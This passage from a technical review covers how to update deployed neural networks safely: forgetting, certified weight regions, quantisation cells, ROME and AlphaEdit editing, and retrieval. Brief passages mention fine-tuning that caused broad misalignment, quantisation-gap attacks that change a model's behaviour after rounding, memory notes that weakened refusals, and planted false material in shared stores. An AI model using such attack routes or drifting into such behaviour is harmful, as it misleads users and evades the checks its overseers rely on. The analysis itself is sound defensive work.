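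Their theory doesn't exactly match their experiments. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence, but the proof puts the old and new models in the opposite order from the measure that best predicted forgetting. The proof's version still explained 93 percent of the variation in the digit experiment, so the order may not matter much there. They also say nobody yet knows why a large divergence on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

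Supervised fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if the training answers are well chosen. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network on the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A developer could approximate this for a language model by sampling several answers from it and training it on the correct ones.

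Reinforcement learning is still not safe in itself. The tests for forgetting in language models covered knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, following instructions and programming, but not whether the models still refused harmful requests. In the o3-mini experiment, training the model on its own answers still caused broad misalignment because the reward favoured wrong answers.

### Testing the updated model

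Factories face a simpler version of the same problem, because products and cameras change and inspection networks have to be updated to match. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) describes a system that fine-tunes an inspection network on recent production images, then checks it on a mixture of recent and original data. The system labels the new images automatically, and its filter let through only 8 percent of the mislabelled ones. The updated networks improved by up to 14 percent on production data for printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles, without getting worse on the original data.

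Checking both datasets is the minimum. In *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for industrial inspection, what counts as normal differs from one component to the next, so the old definition of a defect may need validation for each new product. Results also depend on how the tasks are sequenced, much as persistent fast weights depend on the order in which a model reads its inputs.

A test that counts only right and wrong answers can also miss the early stages of forgetting. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) defines forgetting as a loss of margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score leads the others. If the correct answer leads by 5 points before an update and by 0.1 afterwards, accuracy is unchanged, but the next update could easily make the answer wrong. Recording margins along with accuracy would take little extra computation, since the network already calculates the scores.

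For a language model, the harder task is choosing test questions outside the new subject. A developer who taught GPT-4o about car maintenance would have little reason to ask it how to make money quickly. A fixed set of broad questions helps, but each one must be asked many times. If a model gives misaligned answers 3 percent of the time, there is about a one in four chance that asking 44 questions once each will produce no misaligned answers.

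Retraining can also break a proven property, as it did in the one-weight network, and *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) warns that this is likely over successive rounds. Methods that protect old answers do not necessarily prevent it. Suppose the developer of the two-weight network had proved that the output for (0, 1) never falls below −0.5. Replay and EWC both kept the old task's answer at exactly 1, but both let the output for (0, 1) fall below −0.5. To preserve the property, the developer would have had to keep w₂ at or above −0.5, but then the network could not have fit both the old and new examples.

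## Keeping updates inside a proven region

A developer can also start from the property and calculate in advance which weights satisfy it. In the one-weight network, those are the values of w up to 1. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose doing the same for larger networks. They compute a set of weights, prove the property for the whole set, and confine every later update to it.

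Elastic weight consolidation only discourages changes to important weights, whereas a proven region sets a hard limit. A proven region also covers weights that nobody has tested. A Lyapunov proof for an adaptive controller does this too, but a proven region works with any learning rule and the Lyapunov proof does not.

### Two regions for the same property

Take a network with two positive weights, v and w, and an input x between 0 and 1:

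y = v·max(0, w·x)

The output is largest at x = 1, where it equals v·w, so the property y ≤ 1 holds exactly when v·w ≤ 1. The pairs of weights that satisfy this lie under a curve, and that region is awkward to work with in a large network. A box is simpler because each weight has its own limits. If v is at most V and w is at most W, the output is at most V·W, so any box with V·W ≤ 1 is safe. For example, the upper limits (V, W) can be (1, 1) or (0.8, 1.25).

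Suppose the released weights are v = 0.8 and w = 0.9, and a new example has input x = 1 and target output 1. The network outputs 0.72, so the error is −0.28. The slope is −0.252 for v and −0.224 for w. With a learning rate of 1, the gradient step would change the weights to v = 1.052 and w = 1.124. The output would then be 1.18, which would break the property.

The program then projects the proposal into the box by moving each weight that is over its limit back to the limit. In the first box, this gives (1, 1) and an output of 1. In the second, it gives (0.8, 1.124) and an output of 0.90. More steps would bring the second network's output close to 1 too, but only because training can change w. Developers often train just the last layer, which here is v. The table shows the highest output each box allows at x = 1.

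| Weights trained | Limits (1, 1) | Limits (0.8, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| v only | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| w only | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the second box, training v alone can't raise the output. Both boxes have an area of 1, so their size gives no reason to prefer either. Combining the looser limit from each box doesn't work, because it would allow v = 1 and w = 1.25, which produce an output of 1.25.

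### Proving a property for a whole box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start with a score φ that measures the model's error on one example, and a limit δ on the average score over the original task's data. They call an update method δ-safe if the updated model stays within this limit whatever new dataset the method receives. A locally invariant domain is a connected set of weights that contains the released weights and whose members all stay within the limit. Any update method that stays inside such a domain is δ-safe.

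This definition doesn't require the model to perform well on the new task, so a method that never changes the weights is δ-safe if the released model was already within the limit. The researchers therefore look for the largest domain they can find, and they search only boxes because searching over arbitrary shapes is intractable.

To check a box, the program uses interval bounds, which means it tracks a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network instead of a single number. If an input of 2 meets a weight between 0.8 and 1, the product lies between 1.6 and 2. To add two intervals, the program adds their lower ends and their upper ends, and it applies a ReLU to each end separately. At the last layer, it compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for each wrong one. If the right answer's score is higher in every comparison, every network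 in the box gets that example right. The certified accuracy is the share of examples that pass. The check takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) presented a predecessor of this approach, called InterContiNet. It starts with wide intervals for the network's weights and shrinks them until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary accuracy. The intervals for each new task must lie inside those for the previous task. In one run, the network had an accuracy of 95.3 percent on its first task and the fraction was 95 percent, so later training could not reduce its accuracy on that task's training examples below about 90.5 percent.

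Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead try to enlarge the box, by maximising

size of box + λ × (δ − worst-case error)

The program alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ. When the worst-case error exceeds δ, the program raises λ, which increases the penalty on an oversized box. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability of the right answer as a smooth substitute. The program then certifies the true accuracy of the finished box, because the search alone doesn't guarantee it.

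Smaller boxes from early in the search left the most room for learning a second task. Later steps seemed mainly to widen the limits on weights that barely affected the output. The researchers therefore save boxes throughout the search and certify each one. During later training, they project the proposed weights onto the nearest box, or onto the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

Developers can also steer the search for a region. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20 percent when the search was unsteered. Accuracy averaged 73 percent, with wide variation between runs, when the researchers froze 82.5 percent of the weights and used a sample of the second task's data to decide which ones to leave free. Without that sample, the best average was 39 percent. A developer who knows roughly what the next update will be can choose a much better region, and the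 guarantee still holds if the forecast is wrong.

### What the experiments guaranteed

Both papers use the MNIST digits, split into five pairs that the network learns one after another. In the easiest version, the network is given the pair each digit belongs to. In the second, it labels every digit as one of two classes. In the hardest, it must identify the digit without being given the pair. The table shows average accuracy (%) over all five pairs in the tests by Wołczyk and colleagues, whose network had two hidden layers of 400 units.

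| Method | Pair known | Two classes | Ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one pair after another | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 |
| Matching the old outputs | 97.0 | 82.8 | 49.4 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 |
| Training on all pairs together | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

The guarantee lowers accuracy only a little compared with other methods that store no old data. But in the two harder versions, all of these methods are much less accurate than training on all the data together, so a developer who can keep the old data loses a lot of accuracy by relying on a region alone.

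Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. Over 100 runs, their method was competitive with the alternatives in the harder versions. InterContiNet's intervals often collapsed, leaving little room to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trace this to numerical instability, and note that the learning rates in the InterContiNet paper's appendix range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰.

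Training on two pairs took 43 seconds with the new method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to computing the box, but by their figures this took 13 of the 27 extra seconds, just under half.

For colour photographs, a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, was trained on the first task. Most of it was then frozen so that only the final classifier could change. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, the method was more accurate than the alternatives, though its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy it achieved. This gap is normal because a guarantee describes the worst network in the proven region.

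In the experiments with language models, the researchers certified even less of the network. Five models turned comments into embeddings, and a single added layer classified the comments as hateful or not. The researchers trained this layer on one dataset, certified a box for it and then updated it on five others. They obtained useful lower bounds on the original task, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new one. They describe this as the first evidence that such guarantees can work in real systems built on language models. That is fair, but the language models themselves never changed, and the guarantee would not cover fine-tuning them.

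### Why the bounds become loose

Interval arithmetic does not track which values depend on each other. Suppose a unit outputs h, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The next layer computes 2h and h, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first. The true result is h, so it still lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic, however, subtracts an interval of 0.5 to 1.5 from an interval of 1 to 3 and gets −0.5 to 2.5, which is three times as wide. Every further layer can add error of this kind.

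Uncertainty in the early layers passes through the most arithmetic, so the search tends to leave those layers almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network may in effect be frozen, and write that useful guarantees for large models require careful design and choice of settings. The last layers are less constrained, which may be enough for a classifier with a fixed set of features, but probably not for a model that has to acquire new ones.

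The bounds can be loose even for a single layer, because the program picks the worst weights separately for each example. Suppose y = w·x, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and the correct output is non-negative at both x = 1 and x = −1. A negative w fails the first example and a positive w fails the second, so the certified accuracy is zero. But no single w fails both, so the true accuracy is at least 50 percent.

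### What the proof says about old and new inputs

The proof for the two-weight network covers every x between 0 and 1. The certificates in both papers cover only average accuracy on a set of examples, which is a much weaker property. If 100 of 10,000 examples show a rare and dangerous fault, an updated model could get all 100 wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. The developer can set a separate limit for those 100, but then has little data for it.

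The number of examples matters because the real property concerns all inputs of the same kind. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a correction from the certified accuracy. For N independent examples and a chance β that the guarantee is wrong, it is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With β = 5 percent, this comes to 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples, 3.9 for 1,000 and 12.2 for 100. The correction is valid only if the examples were not used to train the network or choose the box. The paper specifies held-out examples, although its pseudocode uses the same dataset for training and computing the box. InterContiNet makes no such correction and computes its guarantees on the training set, which its paper lists as a limitation.

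No correction covers a change in the kind of input, though such a change is often why the network is updated. If a hospital retrains a network because it has bought a new scanner, the guarantee covers only images from the old one. The developer could compute interval bounds over a range of inputs as well as a range of weights, as in the two-weight example, but the bounds would be even looser.

Many properties of a chatbot are also hard to write as a score. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues leave φ unspecified and suggest that a publisher could use a region to let customers fine-tune a model without eroding its alignment. Someone would first have to define alignment for a given set of weights. One could list 1,000 harmful requests and require that, for each, the most likely first word of the reply remain the first word of a refusal. This property is precise, but a model could satisfy it and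 still apologize and then help, or help with a request that isn't on the list. A proof would establish the property for the listed requests, but the developer would still need ordinary tests for everything else.

### A file that stays the same

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) confines updates to a region for a different purpose. It starts with language models stored at four bits per weight. Each weight is stored as one of 16 codes, and a scale shared by a block of weights converts the code into a number. All the values that round to the same code form an interval, which the paper calls a cell. An update that stays within the cells changes the weights the model uses, but rounding the updated weights gives back the released file.

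Their method, CellFill, trains a number z for each weight and computes

new weight = stored weight + room × tanh(z)

The room is the distance from the stored weight to the nearer edge of its cell, minus a small safety margin. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its cell. As with LoRA, the values of z come from two much smaller tables, which the developer distributes as a separate file.

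Liu and colleagues prove that rounding returns the same codes, as long as the scales are frozen and the computer stores the new weights precisely enough. The second condition failed in their first run on a model with eight billion weights, where 19,791 weights landed outside their cells because 16-bit numbers could not represent small enough differences in some blocks. Freezing about 272,000 weights solved this. In two long runs on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion still left its cell at the sixth update. The researchers found these failures because they check every weight after each update, a sensible precaution even with a proof.

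The reported results on learning are all measurements. In the main test, a model with 1.7 billion weights was taught 291 facts, mostly about drug approvals, lottery draws and rocket launches. Its score on 507 questions about these facts rose from 1.6 to 95.7 percent, and the stored file stayed the same.

### Whether an unchanged file preserves test results

Suppose an output is the sum of ten connections that carry the same input x, each with a stored weight of 0.1, so the output is x. If the neighbouring codes stand for 0 and 0.2, every value between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1. An update can move all ten weights to 0.14 without changing the file of rounded weights. But the output computed from the unrounded weights is now 1.4x, so a proof that it never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1 no longer applies. The rounding grid determines how far a weight can move without changing the file, regardless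 of the property being proved.

The measurements show the same thing. The table gives the change in benchmark scores, in percentage points, between the released four-bit model and the updated one. Each row is a single run.

| Model size (billions of weights) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | +2.0 | +1.3 | −6.8 | −2.8 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +2.9 | −6.1 | −5.4 |
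| 8 | +4.3 | +7.0 | −7.1 | −2.3 |
| 27 | +10.1 | +7.6 | −2.5 | −2.9 |
| 32 | +1.7 | +2.3 | −4.1 | +0.9 |

Scores on the two sets of science questions (ARC) rose, while scores on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell at every size. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

The cells also contain useless models. In one run, ordinary adapter training had gone badly wrong, and the researchers moved the weights back into their cells. Every weight then rounded to its released code, but the model's perplexity on a standard text was about 2.1 million, compared with 24 for the released version. So no proof could guarantee even basic competence for every set of weights inside those cells. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict changes in behaviour from how far the weights were allowed to move. For random changes inside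 the cells, the prediction was too low by a factor of 16 to 383.

They acknowledge that the released model's test results do not carry over to the updated model, which an auditor would have to test again. This weakens their opening argument that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification. The file remains certified even though users are talking to a different model. A malicious update could also pass the file check, since the check doesn't examine what the model has learned. Liu and colleagues point out that attackers already use the same gap between stored and full-precision weights to make a model behave differently after rounding.

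Leaving the released file unchanged does make rollback exact, because deleting the update restores the tested model. An ordinary adapter kept in a separate file also allows exact rollback. In a direct comparison, the adapter scored 95.5 percent on the new facts and CellFill scored 93.3, a difference that could be chance, and both harmed the model's predictions on unrelated text about equally. CellFill's advantage is that a developer can merge the update into the weights and still recover the released file by rounding. But rounding also erases the new facts, so the device needs either the extra file or more than four bits per weight to keep them.

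A developer could still use the cells in a proof by computing a region for a stated property, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do, and confining updates to the part of that region that lies inside the cells. Both guarantees would then hold, but today's interval bounds would probably leave very little room for updates in a model of this size.

### When the region runs out of room

Every new task adds limits, so a region can only shrink unless the developer computes a new one. In four sequences on the 1.7-billion-weight model, each update by Liu and colleagues left 78 to 85 percent of the remaining room. At 80 percent per update, about a quarter of the original room is left after six updates. The model can therefore gradually lose its ability to learn while still passing every check.

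One solution is to round the current weights to a new file and start again with fresh cells. In a run of six tasks on an eight-billion-weight model, the researchers did this after every second task and also replayed old material, but the model's score on a newly taught task still fell from 76 percent for the first to 38 percent for the last. Scores also fell, though less steeply, in a comparison run without the cell limits, so lack of room is only part of the cause. Rounding to a new file also lowered the benchmark average by about 0.8 points, and each new file is a new release that needs its own tests.

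Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can similarly recompute their box around the current weights if the developer has kept some old data. Recomputing it greatly improved learning on the harder digit tasks. However, the program draws only 200 stored examples per task for each new box, and the correction for such a small sample is 8.7 percentage points. The developer also loses some of the convenience of the original idea, which was to finish the proof before release and not need the old data again.

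A larger safe region doesn't help if the new example contradicts the property. If the two-weight network had to output 1.2 at x = 1, no safe region could contain a solution. Projection would keep the output at or below 1, and the developer would need validation to check whether that limit is still right.

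## Adding one new fact: training, editing or retrieval

Often a developer only wants to update one fact in a released model, not teach it a new task. Suppose the model learned in training that the mayor of Port Ellery, an invented town, is Alice Tan, but the town has since elected Ben Osei. The developer can train the model on text about the election, edit the weights directly, or leave the weights unchanged and give the model a document to read when someone asks who the mayor is.

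### Training on the news

To train on the news, the developer writes some sentences about the election and fine-tunes the model or an adapter on them. The SEAL experiments suggest that one sentence is rarely enough.

The model may also give the new answer for some wordings of a question but not others. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, trained adapters for models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights on hundreds of short facts. With a perfect filter for false claims, the smallest model chose the right answer for 86 percent of the new facts in their original wording, but only 62 percent in other wordings. A model trained this way might complete "The mayor of Port Ellery is" with Osei's name and still give Tan's when asked who runs the town.

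The training also caused some forgetting. Models that learned most of 100 changed facts kept 91 to 93 percent of the other facts they had learned earlier, compared with 97 percent for models that learned few of the changes.

An adapter's weights have no labels showing which of them store the mayor's name, so the developer has to trace the fact through the training records. Deleting the adapter removes the fact and everything else the adapter learned. To remove only the fact, the developer must train a new adapter without the sentences that state it. In either case, the developer needs to repeat the old tests and ask about the mayor in several wordings.

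### How ROME edits a fact

An editing method directly calculates new weights for one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), an early and influential editing method.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looks for where a model retrieves a fact. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. They then added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Keeping the noise, they restored one piece of the original activity at a time. Restoring layer 15's activity at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at this position came from the MLPs in the middle layers,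 and little came from attention.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat the MLP's down-projection as a memory, much as test-time training does. The earlier part of the MLP turns the subject into a key, and the down-projection W turns the key into a value that carries facts about the subject. To edit a fact, ROME

1. runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averages the results to get the key k;
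2. uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Port Ellery is a";
3. changes W so that k returns v.

Only the third step changes any weights. The formula is

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. C is a table that records how strongly the parts of the key vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. The table of changes has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row, so the developer can store the whole edit as two lists of numbers.

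On a set of 10,000 factual questions, the unedited model was right 22.2 percent of the time. It was right 99.8 percent of the time after ROME edits and 99.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A good score on the edited question is therefore easy to get, and it is harder to get one without changing other facts.

### What happens to the neighbouring facts

A down-projection with two weights and one output shows why. Let W = (2, 5). The key for Port Ellery is (1, 0), so the output is 2, which later layers turn into "Alice Tan". Suppose an output of 12 would give "Ben Osei".

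If the parts of the keys are uncorrelated and equally strong, C drops out of the formula:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This is a gradient step with a learning rate just large enough to remove the error. It adds 10 × (1, 0), which gives W = (12, 5).

A neighbouring town, Port Amble, has the key (0.6, 0.8). Its output was 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 and is now 0.6 × 12 + 0.8 × 5 = 11.2. It increased by 6, which is 60 percent of the change at Port Ellery, although nothing has happened in Port Amble. The output for a town with the key (0, 1) would not have changed.

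ROME uses C to protect keys that are common in ordinary text. If the only keys in the text are Port Amble's and the one at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), and Port Amble's occurs nine times as often, the full formula reduces the change at Port Amble from 60 to about 10 percent. But it raises the change at the rarer key from 80 to 118 percent. The protection therefore depends on the sample of text, and the side effects shift towards inputs that are rare in it.

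This arithmetic could help a developer choose which tests to repeat. For each old test question, a program can record the keys that reach the edited layer and calculate how far the edit moves their outputs. If no output moves, the model's answer is unchanged and the old result still holds. In a large model most questions will show at least a small change, so the developer would have to repeat the questions with the largest changes first.

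### Facts that follow from the new one

Osei's election also changes the right answers to some other questions, such as where the mayor of Port Ellery was born, but it doesn't change who was mayor ten years ago. ROME writes its edit at Port Ellery's key, so a question that names Osei instead of the town, such as "Which town is Ben Osei mayor of?", may not use the edit. A test of only the edited sentence and its paraphrases would miss such a failure.

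*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 506,035 question-answer pairs based on changes to Wikidata, a public database, between February and July 2024. The benchmark includes questions that combine two facts. For example, one question combines the facts that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so the model has to supply it.

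Both facts in each combination come from the list of changes, so the model has been taught both. This is a fair test of reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the model can combine a new fact with one it already knew. If the model already knows Osei's birthplace, the developer still has to check that it connects the birthplace to the new mayor. Only about 3.9 percent of the changes could form a combined question, which suggests that a developer would have to write many such tests by hand.

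### Many edits in a row

Suppose the developer notices the wrong answer for Port Amble and edits its output back to 5.2. This edit adds −6 × (0.6, 0.8) to W, which goes from (12, 5) to (8.4, 0.2). Port Ellery's output falls from 12 to 8.4, and the model may no longer name Osei. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) calls this retroactive edit forgetting and lists it and the loss of general ability as main failures of long sequences of edits.

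*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent such damage by allowing changes only in directions that a chosen set of preserved keys does not use. If Port Amble's key is in that set, the only direction left in the small example is (0.8, −0.6). An edit of 12.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (10, −7.5) gives Port Ellery its new output of 12 and leaves Port Amble's unchanged at 5.2. However, the output for the town with the key (0, 1) drops from 5 to −2.5, which the simpler edit would have left at 5. If the developer protects that key too, no direction remains, so no edit is possible. Real layers have thousands of directions, and the full method also penalises large changes and damage to earlier edits.

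Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated and extended the original tests. They edited facts in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones. After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B preferred the new answer 99.3 percent of the time, and 93.4 percent with reworded prompts, but its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 to 69.0. The mathematics protects only the sampled keys, so this drop doesn't contradict it, but a developer could easily read "preserved knowledge" as covering more.

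The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer as the edits accumulated (%).

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The test compares the probabilities of two answers, so choosing at random would score 50 percent. All four models score close to that after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports a marked decline with existing methods after 5,000 of 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B.

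The damage extended to behaviour unrelated to the edited facts. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound similar, fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. A developer who makes many factual edits therefore has to repeat the safety tests, even if each edit only changes something harmless, such as the name of a mayor.

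Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models produced incoherent text while scoring well on the comparison of probabilities. They could not tell whether the editing or a bug in the published code caused this. Either way, the developer should read some complete answers before relying on such a score.

The method does not transfer to every model. After 2,000 edits, Phi-3 preferred the new answer 48.9 percent of the time and Gemma-2 45.3 percent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a difference in how these models arrange and rescale their layers. An editing method that passes its tests on one model may therefore need separate verification on another.

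### Making successive edits agree

In the small example, W = (12, −2.5) gives both towns the right output. A program given both facts together can calculate these weights in one step, while one that makes each edit separately ends up with a compromise. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an update that handles facts one at a time but gives the same weights as solving for all of them together. The update keeps a running sum that describes the keys of all earlier edits, and calculates each new key and error from the original weights.

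The analysis also explains why older methods fail as edits accumulate. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper bound on the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, the bound grows with the logarithm of that number. With the joint solution, the bound stays constant. The proof assumes a fixed limit on the size of the keys and errors, which may not hold when a model is close to collapse. Exact equivalence also requires that an edit in one layer doesn't change the keys in the next.

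Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time, which is a harsher test than editing in batches of 100. AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. The table gives the results of Liu and colleagues' method for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact (%).

| Measure | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, original wording | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| New answer, other wordings | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
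| Unrelated answers preserved | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |

The stability of the general scores is an advance, but Liu and colleagues also describe performance as high on all three editing measures, which doesn't fit the middle rows of the table. After 10,000 edits, the model gives the new answer to only about half of the reworded questions. The score for unrelated answers is very low even at 1,000 edits, where the table begins. Strict scoring may explain some of this, and the table doesn't give the unedited model's score for comparison. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, the scores on the three measures after 10,000 edits are better, at 90.9, 84.5 and 37.2 percent.

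The size of the weights could serve as a warning during a long sequence of edits. With one older method, their size rose steeply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy dropped. With the new method, the weights in the first edited layer still grew by about a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

Several edits about the same subject are harder still, because ROME takes the key from the subject alone. If Port Ellery also gets a new deputy mayor and a new police chief, all three edits change the value at nearly the same key and interfere with one another. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a study of same-subject edits, reports that its own method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3 percent after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

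Ten thousand edits is not many for a model that has to stay current. The Wikidata benchmark has about 3,350 question-answer pairs for each day it covers, so at that rate 10,000 edits would cover about three days.

### Tracing and removing an edit

A developer who has stored a single ROME edit can subtract it and recover the old weights, apart from rounding error. Even without that record, the edit leaves a trace in the weights because of its unusual mathematical form. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this trace to identify the edited layer and the type of fact involved, which could help an auditor who doesn't trust the developer's list of edits.

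Subtracting an edit to undo it works less well after later edits. In the two-town example, the separate edits gave W = (8.4, 0.2). Subtracting the first edit, (10, 0), leaves (−1.6, 0.2), which changes Port Amble's output from 5.2 to −0.8. The second edit had corrected an error caused by the first, so once the first is removed, that correction produces an error of its own.

The joint solution avoids this problem because it depends on the facts only through sums. The developer could subtract Port Ellery's terms from the sums, recalculate the weights and get what the remaining facts alone would have produced. For Port Amble, the result is the original (2, 5).

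### Reading the answer from a document

With retrieval, the developer puts the town's notice of Osei's election in a store of documents, where a search program can find it when someone asks about the mayor. Proofs about the weights remain correct, but the answer now also depends on what the store contains.

An answer is easy to trace to its source if the system logs which documents it used. The developer can remove the fact by deleting the notice. The next request then gets exactly the input it would have had before the notice was added, but only if no other document, summary or cache contains a copy.

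Much of the old test evidence can also remain valid. After the notice is added, a program can rerun the search for every test question. If the search returns the same text as before, the model receives the same input and, with random word choice switched off, gives the same answer. Testers need to rerun the model only on questions whose retrieved text has changed. Adding one notice to a store of a million documents should affect very few questions, though a change to the search program itself could affect them all.

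Retrieval can fail even when the notice is correct. The search may miss it, or may return last year's council minutes, which name Tan. Deleting the minutes would remove a correct record of last year, so each document needs a date and the model has to use it. The tests should include questions about both the present and the past, with the documents in different orders.

The model may also give its old answer even when it has been given the notice. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested something similar by asking language models to judge whether claims were true. Each claim came with a supporting source, and the models were told that any source given was correct. When the claims were about invented people, phi4, a model with 14 billion weights, accepted 99 percent of them, and the smaller Llama 3.2 accepted 65 percent. When the claims changed a fact about the real world, phi4 accepted only 30 percent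 and Llama 3.2 only 40 percent.

These updates were invented, so the judges would have been right to doubt them in the real world, but here the judges were not following their instructions. The judges had to give a verdict on a claim rather than answer a user's question, and neither is a leading model. The experiment shows that a trusted document doesn't always override what a model learned in training, but not how often a document would fail to do so in a well-designed retrieval system.

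*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, a system meant to reduce the conflict by selecting relevant facts from the retrieved text and lowering the probability of the model's original answer. For example, if the model gave Tan a probability of 55 percent and Osei 45 percent after reading the notice, halving Tan's probability would change the answer to Osei. Jung and colleagues report better results than existing lifelong editing methods on three benchmarks. But the same adjustment would help a mistaken notice override a correct answer, so the quality of the store matters even more.

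### Persistent memory and who can write to it

A persistent memory works like a document store that the system itself can add to. If a user mentions that Osei has won, the system might save a note and read it in later sessions. The note may not record where the claim came from, or whether Osei had won the election or only the party's nomination. Deleting the town's notice would not delete a note the system had made from it.

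The developer also has to decide who shares a note. As with fast weights, giving each user a separate memory keeps mistakes from reaching other users but means there are many more versions to test. A shared memory spreads errors as quickly as useful corrections. The experiments with self-modifying agents showed that notes about successful work can weaken refusals while the weights stay the same.

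Anyone who can write to a shared store can change the answers other people get from the system. An editor may do this by accident, or an attacker may plant false material. Permission to write to the store is therefore close to permission to release a new version, and needs similar controls. At a minimum, the system should record the author and source of each entry and keep older copies so an administrator can undo a bad change.

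### Which claims to accept

Someone or something has to decide that the fact is true, whether it goes into the weights or a store. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested several ways to automate this decision for a model that learns from a stream of claims.

Their stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, along with false claims. Most of the experiments described here used 171 false claims, 30 percent of the total. About half of the false claims were about invented people, and the rest contradicted real facts that the model had already learned. Each claim appeared twice, and those that passed the checks were used to train an adapter for the model. Later experiments added 100 legitimate updates, each changing a known fact and counted as true.

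Some continual-learning methods select the most surprising inputs, meaning those to which the model gives a low probability. These inputs may contain new information, but they also include false claims about known facts. With this rule, the model learned 84 to 93 percent of all the false claims and at least 99 percent of those about known facts. Choosing the same number of claims at random admitted a similar share of false claims overall, so selecting for surprise provided no protection against them.

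Ordinary regression tests, which check that old answers are still right, can miss a newly learned false claim. Metales and Grabenheinrich trained on groups of claims and undid the training whenever the model's performance on a set of unrelated facts dropped too far. With a simulated judge that was right 70 percent of the time, the test lowered the share of new facts learned from 67 to 40 percent. False claims still made up about 15 percent of what the model trained on, with or without the test. A false name for Port Ellery's mayor barely changes answers about other subjects, so a test of those subjects can't find it.

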